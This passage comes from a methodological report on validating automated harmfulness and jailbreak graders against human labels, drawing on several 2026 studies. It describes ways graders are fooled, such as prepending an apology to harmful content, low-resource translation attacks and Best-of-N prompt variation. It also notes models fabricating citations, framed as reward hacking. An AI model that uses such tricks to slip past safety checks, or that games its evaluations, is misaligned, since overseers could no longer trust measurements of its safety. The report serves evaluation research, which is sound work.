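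Some datasets keep only grader positives from the start. In *Defense-as-Skill*, Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built a collection of malicious add-ons for coding agents by having one model rewrite each add-on until a grader confirmed that the agent had misbehaved or the budget ran out. They kept only the 206 confirmed attacks, so the dataset counts any false positives as attacks and omits any successful attacks that the grader missed.

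Researchers may also deliberately include hard cases in the sample. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Park, Park and colleagues (2026) study how a model's leaning towards refusal or compliance changes as it writes, using a grader's yes-or-no label for each response. To check the graders, they labelled 240 responses, including many chosen because the graders disagreed on them. They warn that the proportions in this sample are not attack success rates.

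Accuracy on such a sample is also hard to interpret. When two yes-or-no graders disagree about a response, exactly one of them is right, so their accuracies on those responses must average 50%, however good both are elsewhere. An enriched sample is useful for seeing what kinds of mistakes a grader makes. It can also yield ordinary error rates, but only if every kind of response had some chance of selection and the researchers record each response's chance and weight the response by its inverse, as with the weights of 2 and 11.5 above.

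### Sample size means the number of harmful responses

A grader validated on 1,000 responses may have been tested on very few harmful ones, and recall is calculated only from those. At a base rate of 2%, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 harmful responses. The next table shows how wide the interval for recall is when a grader catches 90% of the harmful responses in a sample, and how many randomly chosen responses people would have to label to find that many harmful ones.

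| Harmful responses in sample | 95% interval for recall | Labels needed at 45.3% harmful | Labels needed at 6.9% harmful | Labels needed at 2% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 74% to 97% | 66 | 434 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 83% to 94% | 221 | 1,445 | 5,000 |
| 300 | 86% to 93% | 662 | 4,335 | 15,000 |

With 30 harmful responses, the interval for the grader's miss rate is wide enough to include both 25% and almost zero. Increasing the number to 300 narrows the interval to about a third of that width, because the width shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample size.

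The precision of the estimated false-positive rate likewise depends on the number of harmless responses in the sample. These are plentiful when harm is rare, but the rate then has to be estimated more precisely. If only 2% of responses are harmful, a false-positive rate of a few percent can produce more false positives than true positives. A grader that makes no false positives on 100 harmless responses could still have a false-positive rate of up to 3.7%.

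Measuring a grader's errors in each category takes far more labels than measuring its overall accuracy. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as agents that carry out office tasks with simulated tools while an attacker presses them to break the rules. A GPT-5.4 grader marked each run safe or unsafe, and people checked 160 of the 25,728 runs. Those 160 runs cover 16 categories of risk, an average of 10 per category. If the grader is right on 9 of 10, its accuracy in that category could be anywhere from 60% to 98%. To find 30 unsafe runs in every category, people would have to label about 1,000 runs even if every category had the average attack success rate of 47.1%. A sample of 160 is enough to estimate overall accuracy and to reveal a category where the grader fails nearly every time, but not to rank the categories by grader accuracy.

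These intervals assume that the labels are independent, which is often untrue. If the 200 flagged responses in the invented evaluation came from only 20 requests, with 10 responses each, a grader that misread one request would probably misjudge several of the responses to it. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of responses per request and ρ is the correlation between errors on the same request. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so the 200 labels give about the same precision as 54 independent ones. Choosing more requests and labelling fewer responses to each avoids most of this loss.

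### Who labels the responses and what they see

Park and colleagues had two of the paper's own authors label the sample separately. Authors understand their definition of harm better than anyone they could hire, but they also know which result would help the paper. Labelling separately keeps them from copying each other, though they may still hope for the same result and share the same blind spots.

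Jia and colleagues paid four undergraduate and graduate students with backgrounds in AI $35 an hour to label runs, and gave them written guidelines with examples. Each student worked for two hours. Two students labelled each run, so if they split the work evenly, each student labelled 80 runs at about 90 seconds each. That is not long to find the one step that crossed a line, because a run can contain four turns of pressure from the attacker as well as tool calls and tool outputs.

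Whether labellers need to be experts depends on what they are judging. Almost anyone can tell whether a response declines a request, but few people can tell whether a described chemical synthesis would work. Labellers who can't tell will probably judge by how detailed and confident the response is, and a language-model grader may do the same. The grader and the labellers would then agree on wrong labels, and no agreement statistic would detect the error.

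Labellers shouldn't see the grader's verdict, because people who know a response was flagged as harmful tend to find something wrong with it. If that knowledge led the labellers in the invented evaluation to label 10 of the 50 false positives harmful, precision would rise from 75% to 80% without any change in the grader. Jia and colleagues hid the verdicts until the labelling was over. In a stratified sample, the researchers also need to shuffle the flagged and unflagged responses together, or the labellers will soon work out which group they are reading.

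At least two people should label each response, or a good share of the responses, so that agreement between people can be measured. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a study of how often language models invent references, checked an automated grader against the labels of one blinded annotator. Naboulsi notes that this leaves no human-human agreement and no kappa, and contrasts it with a study by Ren and colleagues in which blinded annotators with PhD-level training labelled 300 solutions to science problems.

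Ren and colleagues also kept a set of test labels that they used only once. Researchers often edit a grader's instructions until it agrees better with the labels they have. Agreement on those labels then overstates how well the grader will do on new ones, partly because the edits fit the quirks of that sample. Setting aside some labels until the instructions are final avoids this problem.

### What happens to disputed responses

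When two people disagree about a response, researchers have to settle on one label, keep both or drop the response. In Jia and colleagues' study, the two annotators gave the same label to 128 of the 160 runs, so this choice affects the other 32.

| Comparison | Matching labels | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One person and the other | 128 of 160 | 80.0% |
| Grader and each person separately | 250 of 320 | 78.1% |
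| Grader and the agreed label, disputed runs left out | 109 of 128 | 85.2% |

The second and third rows describe the same verdicts by the same grader. On each of the 32 disputed runs, the grader must match one person and contradict the other, which gives 32 matches out of 64. On the other 128 runs, it matches both people 109 times, which gives 218 out of 256. The total is 250 out of 320. The 85.2% figure is higher only because it excludes the disputed runs, which make up a fifth of the sample and were the hardest for people to judge.

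The grader agrees with a person almost as often as a second person does, 78.1% of the time compared with 80.0%. These figures are comparable because both cover all 160 runs and compare one labeller with another. The 85.2% figure does neither, so it doesn't show that the grader is more reliable than the people. Even a grader that matched every agreed label would reach only 90% on this measure, because it would still contradict one person on each disputed run.

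Human-human agreement of 80% is not especially high for a yes-or-no question. If about half of the labels were "unsafe", in line with the average attack success rate, chance alone would produce about 50% agreement, and kappa would be about 0.6. Counting all 32 disputed runs as unsafe would give an attack success rate 20 points higher than counting them all as safe.

The grader's label differed from the agreed label on 19 of the 128 runs, so its attack success rate on those runs could be off by up to 15 percentage points, depending on how many of the errors cancel out.

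Park and colleagues let their two labellers choose "ambiguous/partial" as well as "safe/refusal" and "harmful compliance". The labellers agreed on 193 of the 240 responses (80.4%, with a kappa of 0.698) and resolved the other 47 by discussion. Calculating kappa before such a discussion is good practice, because the discussion removes the disagreements that kappa measures. Twenty of the 47 disagreements were between "safe" and "ambiguous", so merging those two answers raised agreement to 88.8% and kappa to 0.732.

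The final labels were 74 safe, 108 ambiguous and 58 harmful. Park and colleagues left out the ambiguous responses, 45% of the sample, when they compared the graders with people.

| Grader | Matches human label on the 132 clear responses |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 103 (78.0%) |
| Llama-Guard | 102 (77.3%) |
| HarmBench | 88 (66.7%) |

The paper's attack success rates come from Llama-Guard, which had to label every response as harmful or not, including the ambiguous ones. If ambiguous responses count as not harmful, as Park and colleagues counted them when measuring agreement between the two labellers, Llama-Guard's accuracy on all 240 responses is between 102/240 = 42.5% and 210/240 = 87.5%. The sample has unusually many hard cases, so such responses are probably less common in the full experiment, but the paper's 39.6% average attack success rate still includes some verdicts on ambiguous responses.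 Park and colleagues also conclude that borderline partial compliance remains a source of uncertainty in the labels.

Majority voting among three people keeps every response but hides disagreement, because a 2–1 vote and a 3–0 vote produce the same label. The most informative choice is to keep every response in the calculation, report how many labels were split, and give the grader's agreement with individual people alongside their agreement with each other.

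### When the sample lets a grader be right for the wrong reason

Language models often apologise when they decline a request. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) point out in *Safer or Luckier?* that if 80% of the safe responses in a validation set contain an apology, high agreement with human labels can't show whether the grader recognises safety or has only learned to associate apologies with it.

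In an invented sample of 100 safe and 100 harmful responses, 80 of the safe responses and none of the harmful ones open with an apology. A grader that labels a response safe if it opens with an apology, and harmful otherwise, would catch all 100 harmful responses and wrongly flag 20 safe ones. Its accuracy would be 90% and its kappa 0.80, the same as the HarmBench classifier's on Gao's set. But it would miss every success of an attack that makes the model apologise first and then comply.

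Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether real graders behave like this. They took responses about misinformation, self-harm and three other topics and added a sentence of apology to the start of each, changing nothing else. In one example, the model apologises for being unable to respond and then writes the requested tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. They asked 11 language-model graders whether the original or the apologetic version was safer, when the right answer was always a tie.

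The apologetic version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader and by 83 points with GPT-4o. With Command R, the version without the apology led by 49 points, and Command R Plus was almost unaffected. In a more realistic test, the researchers added the apology to every response from one of the two models being compared. This shifted that model's win rate by more than 2 points with 9 of the 11 graders, and by up to 15 points.

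All 11 graders are models from 2023 and 2024, and they compared pairs of responses rather than labelling single responses as harmful, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to a newer grader answering a yes-or-no question. The more lasting result is that the graders that agreed best with people were not necessarily the ones least affected by the apology. The sample already had 2,303 pairs with three human labels each, so a larger sample of the same kind would not have exposed this weakness.

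Two easy checks can show whether a grader relies on apologies. Researchers can report error rates separately for responses with and without an apology. In the invented set, the apology grader wrongly flags all 20 safe responses that don't apologise. Researchers can also add an apology to harmful responses that people have already labelled and run the grader again. The harmful content is still there, so the human labels still apply and nobody has to relabel the responses.

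Apologies are the most obvious shortcut, but there are others. In the example runs that Jia and colleagues print, the simulated tools' outputs include markers for a critical risk or a call to a forbidden tool. The annotators and the grader both received the tool outputs as part of each run. If those outputs carried the same markers, some of their agreement may come from reading the same flag, and the grader could do worse on an agent whose tool outputs lack such markers.

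### Which label to check

The human labels need to test the verdict used to calculate the headline figure. Most evaluations produce several labels in calculating a published rate, so it is easy to test the wrong one.

Jia and colleagues checked only the GPT-5.4 grader against human labels, but they compare the 12 models by attack success rates averaged over four graders: GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick. Most pairs of graders agree on more than 85% of runs, yet graders can differ widely on particular risks. With GPT-5.4's labels, agents that resist correction and agents that leave no usable audit trail are among the categories with lower attack success rates. With Llama-4-Maverick's labels, they have the highest rates, at 84.7% and 85.0%. The 160 human labels provide some evidence of GPT-5.4's accuracy, but the other three graders make up three quarters of the average,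 and readers can't assume that they are equally accurate.

When researchers apply a cut-off to a grader's scores, for example by counting scores of 3 and above in the published rate, people should check the resulting yes-or-no label. Human and grader scores can be closely correlated even when the grader's are all one point too high. Validating a refusal label also doesn't validate an attack success rate, because a model can agree to write a guide to burgling a neighbour's house and still give no useful instructions.

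In some studies, the headline result counts how many outputs match a written target. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, train models to describe their own hidden behaviours, and a grader compares each description with a target sentence, such as one stating that the model switches from English to French. To check this grader, people would label whether each description matches the target. Whether the model really has the behaviour is a separate question with separate evidence.

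Naboulsi's study shows how a check on one part of a grading system can miss a failure in another. A program looked up each reference in databases of papers and court cases and classified it as real, fabricated or unverifiable. These classifications agreed with the human labels on only 46% of a hand-checked sample, so a language model with web search rechecked every reference classified as fabricated or unverifiable. The system accepted the "real" classifications without rechecking them, a rule that had passed validation on earlier data.

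The rule failed on the new data. For instruction-trained models, correcting it raised the estimated share of responses with a fabricated reference from 31.7% to 34.2% when the prompt was neutral, and from 57.2% to 73.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The uncorrected system had therefore understated the effect of asking for citations by 14 percentage points. Labels on references the system had rejected could not have exposed this error, because it lay entirely among those it had accepted.

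Naboulsi's headline figure is also for whole responses, whereas the system labels individual references, and a response counts as fabricated if any of its references is. If errors were independent, a false-positive rate of 5% per reference would become about 14% for a response with three genuine references. Researchers who want an error rate for the published figure therefore need people to label whole responses, or every reference in each sampled response.

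## Independent tests of harmfulness graders against human labels

Grader developers usually publish their own figures for how well a grader agrees with human labels. In 2026, several other groups tested graders independently and reported accuracies from about 50% to about 95%. The HarmBench classifier was right about 90% of the time in two of these tests and about half the time in another.

### Several graders on the same labelled responses

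In Gao's test on 596 labelled responses, the HarmBench classifier flagged too many responses as harmful, while the three small chat models missed between 35% and 94% of the harmful ones.

Gao recommends using a trained classifier rather than a chat model, but this comparison is too weak to support that. The responses come from HarmBench's own set for validating this same classifier. Gao also ran every model in compressed form to fit on one free graphics card. The compressed classifier's labels matched the original's on 98.7% of responses, but Gao reports no such check for the chat models. The chat models also had to answer "yes" or "no" without reasoning first.

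Mu tested six graders on two labelled sets, and two of the graders that rely on a chat model beat the HarmBench classifier on both. The six were the HarmBench classifier and these five:

- JailbreakBench's grader asks a chat model for a single verdict.
- JailbreakRadar's grader checks whether the response adds anything to the prompt, whether it gives (or shows willingness to give) some of the requested information, and whether it stays on the topic of the request. All three must hold.
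- StrongREJECT gives refusals a score of zero and rates other responses for how specific and convincing they are.
- JADES splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each.
- JailMeter first extracts the parts of the response that bear on the request and then judges only those.

All five used the same "uncensored" Qwen chat model with 27 billion parameters, which Mu chose because it was less likely to refuse to grade harmful text.

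The first set, JailbreakQR, has 400 pairs of a harmful request and a response, produced with five attacks on four older models. Three annotators labelled each pair. Mu counts partial successes as successes, so slightly more than half of the pairs are positive. JADES matched these labels on 92.3% of the pairs, StrongREJECT on 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier on 88.3%.

The second set, JailMeter-Eva, is harder. It has 330 responses from GPT-4o mini to eight attacks, excluding refusals. People labelled 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The counts below are reconstructed from the accuracy, F1, precision and false-positive rates that Mu reports.

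| Labels from | Marked successful | True positives | False positives | Missed | Accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 73 | | | | | |
| JADES | 77 | 67 | 10 | 6 | 95.2% | 87.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 80 | 65 | 15 | 8 | 93.0% | 81.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 85 | 55 | 30 | 18 | 85.5% | 64.7% |
| Always "failed" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 73 | 77.9% | none |

JailbreakBench's grader has an accuracy of 85.5%, compared with 77.9% for a program that always answers "failed". More than a third of the successes the grader reports are false. Its attack success rate is still close to the human one (25.8% against 22.1%) because its 18 missed successes offset most of its 30 false ones. The rate could be much further off on responses with a different mix of errors.

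JADES's makers built JailbreakQR, and JailMeter's makers built JailMeter-Eva. Such a set may share its makers' idea of what counts as a jailbreak, which Mu lists as a limitation. This doesn't seem to explain the ranking, though. JADES came first on both sets, leading StrongREJECT by just under three points on JailbreakQR and just over two points on JailMeter-Eva. JailMeter came no higher than fourth on JailMeter-Eva.

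JADES also leads by only 11 responses on one set and 7 on the other. Mu ran the chat model at a setting where its verdicts can vary between runs, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain the 32-response gap between JADES and JailbreakBench on JailMeter-Eva.

Mu suggests that JADES and StrongREJECT do well because they break the judgment into steps. That may be part of the reason, but JailMeter and JailbreakRadar also use several steps or criteria and did worse. For JailbreakRadar, the definition of success may matter more. Its rules can count a response as a success if it shows willingness to help or gives indirect or fictional content, so it can disagree with human labellers who use a stricter definition even when it applies its own rules correctly.

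Graders can also be misled by text added around a response, even when the harmful content stays the same.

### One attack scored at 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%

How much the choice of grader matters is easiest to see when several graders score the same attack. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests, which gives 150 combinations of request and model for each attack. One attack translates the request into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and translates the model's response back into English. Its success rate depended almost entirely on the grader:

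| Grader | Successes out of 150 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 144 | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 94 | 62.7% |
| Qwen3 chat model with StrongREJECT's instructions | 4 | 2.7% |

The phrase list and the classifier both ranked the translation attack first of the eight, while the chat model ranked it last. The classifier was not more lenient than the chat model on every attack. On one that wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the classifier found no successes and the chat model found 56 out of 150.

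Nguyen and colleagues had no human reference labels, so, as they point out, the disagreement alone can't show which grader is wrong. They did read the 50 responses from one of the models, Vicuna, that the trained classifier graded. In 31, Vicuna had only translated the request back into English. The classifier counted 40 of the 50 as successes, so at least 21 of those 40 were translations, and its precision on these responses was at most 19/40 = 47.5%.

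This is strong evidence against the classifier, at least for this attack, but weaker evidence about the chat model, which found 3 successes among Vicuna's 50 requests. Up to 19 of the responses that the researchers read could have been real successes, and only labels on those responses would show how many the chat model missed.

The three procedures differ in how they handle multiple responses as well as in the grader. The attack produces four responses per request, one for each language. The phrase-list procedure counts a success if any of the four contains no refusal phrase. For the classifier, a separate scoring model picks one response. The chat model scores all four, and the highest score is kept. Some of the spread between 96.0% and 2.7% may therefore come from how each procedure picks responses.

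### Responses that another grader had already flagged

The most pessimistic result is from Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), who claim in *A Coin Flip for Safety* that graders do only slightly better than chance when they evaluate attacks.

The researchers sent 100 HarmBench requests to four open models, both unaltered and with each of four attacks. People rated the responses from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 (partial compliance with significant caveats) and above as harmful. Labellers judged whether the model was complying with the request, not whether its instructions would work.

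The researchers then built a subset of 2,746 responses with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for every pairing of model and attack, so a grader that gives every response the same label is right half the time. They tested four trained graders: the HarmBench classifier, Llama Guard 3, Aegis-Guard and JailJudge. Average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. The HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of Gemma 27B's.

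Changing the cut-off did not help. On Llama 3.1 8B, the chance that JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Random guessing would give 0.5.

These accuracies are far below the 90.1% and 88.3% that Gao and Mu found for the same HarmBench classifier. Schwinn and colleagues attribute the drop to new attacks, new models and new kinds of request, but the way they chose responses probably explains much of it. They first ran StrongREJECT on every response, and people labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They did this to limit labelling costs, because most of the other responses are plain refusals, on which graders and people agree.

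This choice removes most of the easy responses. It also means that StrongREJECT misclassified every harmless response in the sample. StrongREJECT would therefore label everything harmful and score exactly 50% on the balanced subset, however good it is elsewhere. Any grader that makes similar mistakes will be pushed towards 50% too.

In an invented example, two graders, A and B, grade 10,000 responses, of which 1,000 are harmful. Each correctly flags 900 of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 900 of the 9,000 harmless ones, so each is 90% accurate. The table shows that their mistakes overlap heavily.

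| Invented responses | Number | Flagged by B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged by A | 900 | 855 |
| Harmful, missed by A | 100 | 45 |
| Harmless, flagged by A | 900 | 720 |
| Harmless, cleared by A | 8,100 | 180 |

If people label only the responses that grader A flagged, the sample has 900 harmful and 900 harmless responses. Grader B is right on 855 of the harmful ones and 180 of the harmless ones, so its accuracy on this sample is 1,035 / 1,800 = 57.5%. That is close to the 50% expected from random guessing, even though B is right 90% of the time overall.

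The graders in the study seem to share mistakes. Schwinn and colleagues found that on responses the other three graders all got wrong, the remaining grader's accuracy fell to as low as 17%. They also found requests on which the graders nearly all agreed and were consistently wrong.

The audit still matters because flagged responses are the ones that count toward a reported attack success rate. Papers that use StrongREJECT report how many responses or requests it flagged, not how many easy refusals it correctly cleared. Schwinn and colleagues show that many of those flags are wrong and that a second grader does little to separate the correct flags from the wrong ones.

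This defence works best for papers that use StrongREJECT. Papers that use the HarmBench classifier also report responses that it flagged but StrongREJECT cleared. The study has no human labels for those responses, so it can't give the HarmBench classifier's precision in such papers. It also can't measure recall over all responses, because it labels only flagged ones.

The paper gives the number of labels as 6,642 in most places and 6,442 in one. The larger number is probably right, because the researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and paid a labelling company to label another 4,272, for a total of 6,642. The paper also describes the sample as "harmful (1437, 78%) and harmless (5205, 22%)", but 1,437 is 22% of the total and 5,205 is 78%.

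Either the counts or the percentages are the wrong way round. StrongREJECT flagged every response in the sample, so the share that people called harmful is its precision on the sample, either 22% or 78%. The paper also reports that the number of responses falls at each step from rating 1 to rating 5. If so, the top three ratings can't hold more than three fifths of the responses, which rules out 78%. StrongREJECT's precision here was therefore about 22%, much lower than the 81% in Mu's test.

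The two tests used different versions of StrongREJECT and graded different responses. Mu gave a chat model StrongREJECT's written instructions, while Schwinn and colleagues used the small model that StrongREJECT's makers trained for scoring. One of the attacks, Best-of-N, makes up to 10,000 attempts per request with small random changes to the prompt, which produces many harmless responses that a grader could misjudge as harmful.

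In the paper's featured example, Best-of-N had the highest attack success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers corrected each rate by multiplying it by the grader's precision.

The direction of this change is believable, but the correction probably goes too far for an attack with so many attempts. Precision applies to individual flagged responses, while an attack succeeds on a request if any one of its responses is harmful. With a precision of 22%, a request with one flagged response has a 22% chance of being a real success. If the grader's errors were independent, the chance would be 1 − 0.78^5 = 71% with five flagged responses and 92% with ten. The errors probably aren't independent, so the true chances should be lower, but multiplying by 0.22 is right only if each counted success has a single flagged response.

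Schwinn and colleagues calculate how this chance grows with the number of flagged responses, and they recommend collecting several for each request instead of stopping at the first. That seems like good advice. They also released a list of the 41 requests that graders judged most accurately, with an average accuracy of 70%. Accuracy on new responses is probably somewhat lower, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure accuracy. A benchmark of only easy-to-grade requests could also leave out the kinds of harm that most need checking.

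### A grader that nearly doubles the rate

An audit avoids the selection problem if people label responses regardless of how the grader scored them. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, which studied whether models trained the same way are vulnerable to the same attacks. They trained 150 small models and measured how often each one failed to refuse across 3,212 jailbreak prompts.

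Their grader was WildGuard, a trained classifier that labels refusal and harm separately. They used only the refusal label and called a response "vulnerable" if WildGuard did not mark it as a refusal. This positive label therefore includes responses that comply without giving any harmful content.

Two authors separately labelled 400 responses to prompts from two jailbreak collections, without seeing WildGuard's verdicts. They discussed their disagreements before comparing their labels with WildGuard's. The rates below cover the 383 responses from the study's normal sampling, weighted to represent all responses to those prompts and scaled to 1,000.

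| Per 1,000 responses | People: vulnerable | People: not vulnerable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard: vulnerable | 290 | 259 | 549 |
| WildGuard: not vulnerable | 7 | 444 | 451 |
| Total | 297 | 703 | 1,000 |

WildGuard labels 54.9% of responses vulnerable, while human labelers label 29.7% vulnerable. Its recall is 97.7%, but its precision is only 52.8%. It flags 259 of the 703 responses that they did not call vulnerable, a false-positive rate of about 37%.

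Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the 95% interval for WildGuard's rate starts at 48.8% and the interval for the human rate ends at 35.7%. The task isn't simply too ambiguous for people either. The two authors agreed on whether a response was a refusal with a kappa of 0.77, while the kappa between WildGuard and the final labels was 0.38.

Chang and colleagues report a weakness in the human labels. The two authors disagreed 28 times about whether a response was a refusal or harmless compliance, and in 27 of those cases the author who had registered the study's predictions in advance chose "refusal". Changing all 27 to "compliance" would have raised the human rate by about 7 points, to roughly 37%, which is still well below 54.9%.

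The study also gives clearer evidence than the StrongREJECT-flagged sample that attacks make grading harder. In an earlier audit, the same two people labelled 1,200 responses to prompts from seven sources. WildGuard correctly graded 84% of responses to each of the two jailbreak collections and 90.5% to 93.6% of responses to each of the other five. The grader and labellers were the same for all seven sources, and the labels covered responses WildGuard had cleared as well as those it had flagged.

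Chang and colleagues had predicted that WildGuard would reach at least 90% accuracy in this audit and a kappa of at least 0.8 with people, but it reached 88.0% and 0.52. They also checked a second grader, Qwen3Guard. When the two graders agreed, they were right more than 91% of the time, and when they disagreed, Qwen3Guard was right about 60% of the time. Agreement between graders was thus a fairly good sign that they were right on ordinary responses. It was a poor sign in the study by Schwinn and colleagues, which had removed most of the responses that are easy to agree on.

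How much WildGuard's errors matter depends on the claim. Chang and colleagues' main finding concerns which prompts get past a model, not how many do. Two models with the same initial training that differ only in a random setting during later safety training are vulnerable to nearly the same prompts. Two models trained from scratch on the same data with different random seeds have less overlap in the prompts they are vulnerable to.

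In a test on a third set of 1,200 labelled responses from four models, the gap in similarity between the two kinds of pair was 0.156 with human labels and 0.203 with WildGuard's. The interval for the human-label gap excludes zero, so the finding holds, although WildGuard's labels may have somewhat exaggerated it.

Correcting for WildGuard's precision lowered average vulnerability across the 150 models from 52.8% to 27.8%. Comparisons between single models based on WildGuard's labels are also risky. In the third set, WildGuard gave two of the four models the same rate, 49.3%, while human labels gave 26.7% for one and 33.9% for the other. Each of these figures comes from fewer than 300 responses, so part of the difference between the two human-labeled rates may be chance.

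### Error rates that do not fit the published result

MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, published its first complete jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open models, first in plain form and then through eleven attacks. The grader combines several language models. It checks for a refusal, decodes any disguised text, and then scores whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable and whether it gives usable help.

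The grader marked 11.08% of responses unsafe for the plain requests and 18.65% under attack. Maple and colleagues also report that the grader missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones.

These numbers can't all describe the same responses. If the grader wrongly flags 37.9% of safe responses, a model that never gave an unsafe response would still get an unsafe rate of 37.9%, and any unsafe responses would raise it. The published rate under attack is 18.65%, about half that. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives a true unsafe rate of (18.65 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9) = −42%, which is impossible.

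The discrepancy is more likely to come from the responses themselves than from a mistake in the definitions. The figures would be compatible if 37.9% were the share of *flagged* responses that are safe, but Maple and colleagues define the error rates the same way in two places, as shares of the safe and of the hazardous responses.

The error rates come from a separate set of 859 labelled responses, drawn from 15 requests, ten attacks and 12 models. The benchmark used 264 requests, eleven attacks and eight models, and the labelled set has no examples of two attacks that were added to the benchmark later. Many of the benchmark's responses are probably plain refusals, which the grader checks for first and should get right. The labelled set seems to contain far more responses that are hard to judge.

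The false-positive rate on the benchmark's own responses under attack must therefore be much lower than 37.9%, but nobody has measured it. If the grader still catches 83.6% of unsafe responses, these combinations would all produce the published 18.65%:

| True unsafe rate | False-positive rate on the benchmark's responses |
|---|---|
| 0% | 18.7% |
| 5% | 15.2% |
| 10% | 11.4% |
| 15% | 7.2% |
| 22.3% | 0% |

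The true unsafe rate under attack could therefore be anywhere from almost 0% to 22%. Human labels for a random sample of the benchmark's own responses could narrow this range.

The labels are also weaker evidence than the total of 859 suggests, because only the first 40 responses had more than one reviewer. The nine reviewers of those 40 agreed well on the final verdict (reliability 0.88) but less well on the two separate scores (0.54 and 0.63). Maple and colleagues also used the set to choose between candidate graders, so the chosen grader's error rates are probably somewhat better than they would be on new responses of the same kind.

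Maple and colleagues accept that the unsafe rates are not precise, but argue that the grader is stable enough for relative grading. The benchmark divides each model's unsafe rate by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of 0.5 or less is graded "Very Good", between 0.5 and 1.5 "Good", from 1.5 up to 3 "Fair", and anything higher "Poor". "Excellent" requires an unsafe rate of 0.1% or less. They expect dividing by the reference model's rate to offset part of the error that all models share.

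Dividing by the reference model's rate cancels an error that multiplies every model's rate by the same number, such as missing 16.4% of unsafe responses. False positives remain because they add to the rate. If the grader catches 83.6% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones for every model, a reference model with a true unsafe rate of 10% would have a reported rate of 17.4%.

| Model's true unsafe rate | Reported rate | True grade | Reported ratio | Reported grade |
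|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | Excellent | 0.58 | Good |
| 2% | 11.5% | Very Good | 0.66 | Good |
| 10% (reference) | 17.4% | Good | 1.00 | Good |
| 30% | 32.1% | Poor | 1.85 | Fair |

The models are still in the right order, but their grades bunch together. A model that never gave an unsafe response would get the same grade as the reference model. With a 10% false-positive rate, no model could earn "Excellent", whatever the reference model's rate.

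This example assumes that the errors are the same for every model, which is the best case for relative grading. Maple and colleagues say that errors may vary between attacks, hazards and models, and may not cancel in every comparison. If they don't cancel, even the ranking of the models could be wrong.

The same problem affects the benchmark's main measure, the "resilience gap", which is the rise in the unsafe rate from plain requests to attacks and averaged 7.57 points. Subtraction cancels the false positives only if they are equally common in both conditions, and Maple and colleagues report that responses to attacks are harder to grade. If 5% of responses were unsafe in both conditions and the false-positive rate rose from 5% to 13% under attack, the measured gap would be 0.95 × 8 = 7.6 points, even though the attacks had not increased the share of unsafe responses.

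A change in the grader's false-positive rate probably does not explain the gap of about 21 points for the three smaller models. The change would have to be very large, since role-play attacks produced an average unsafe rate of 35.7%. Smaller differences are much less certain. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had lower unsafe rates under attack than without it, and Maple and colleagues list the grader's failure to understand disguised responses as one possible reason.

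### A more favourable test

Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, reach a much more positive conclusion. They tested 37 chat models as graders, each with five kinds of instructions, and found that GPT-4o, several open models with at least 32 billion parameters, and a few smaller ones agree closely with human labels. They call such graders a viable alternative to people for basic quality and security checks.

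Their test has 534 labelled entries in eight parts. Six parts cover unwanted output, such as harmful advice, illegal activity or personal information, and two cover whether statements match or are true. They dropped models in stages, including seven that did not return verdicts in a usable format. To pass the next stage, larger models and those accessed through a company's service needed an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) above 0.9, and smaller ones needed at least 0.85. Three OpenAI models, o1, o1-mini and o3-mini, were excluded because the company's content filters blocked some of the harmful text they were supposed to grade.

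The result is encouraging for ordinary responses, but only 34 of the 534 entries are responses to jailbreak attacks. With so few, a grader that was right on 31 of them would have a 95% confidence interval of 77% to 97% for its accuracy. One annotator labelled every entry, so the graders' scores can't be compared with agreement between humans.

The researchers also chose entries so that about half had positive labels and half had negative ones. With that balance, a grader with 90% precision and 90% recall has a false-positive rate of about 10%. If only 5% of a model's responses were harmful, the same grader would label 14% of them harmful.

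Qwen2.5 7B, the only model in both this test and Gao's, performed very differently in the two. It was the only model with 8 billion parameters or fewer that Biskupski and Kleber kept after the first round of scoring, so its average F1 was at least 0.85. In Gao's test its F1 was 0.29, because it missed 83% of the harmful responses.

Biskupski and Kleber gave the model detailed criteria and asked it to explain its verdict, while Gao asked for one word and did not tune the instructions. Gao's responses came from many attacks on many models, while most of Biskupski and Kleber's were answers to ordinary questions. Biskupski and Kleber's average also includes the two parts unrelated to harm. Any of these differences, or Gao's compression of the model, could have lowered the model's recall, and neither study can show which one did.

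## Tests of refusal graders

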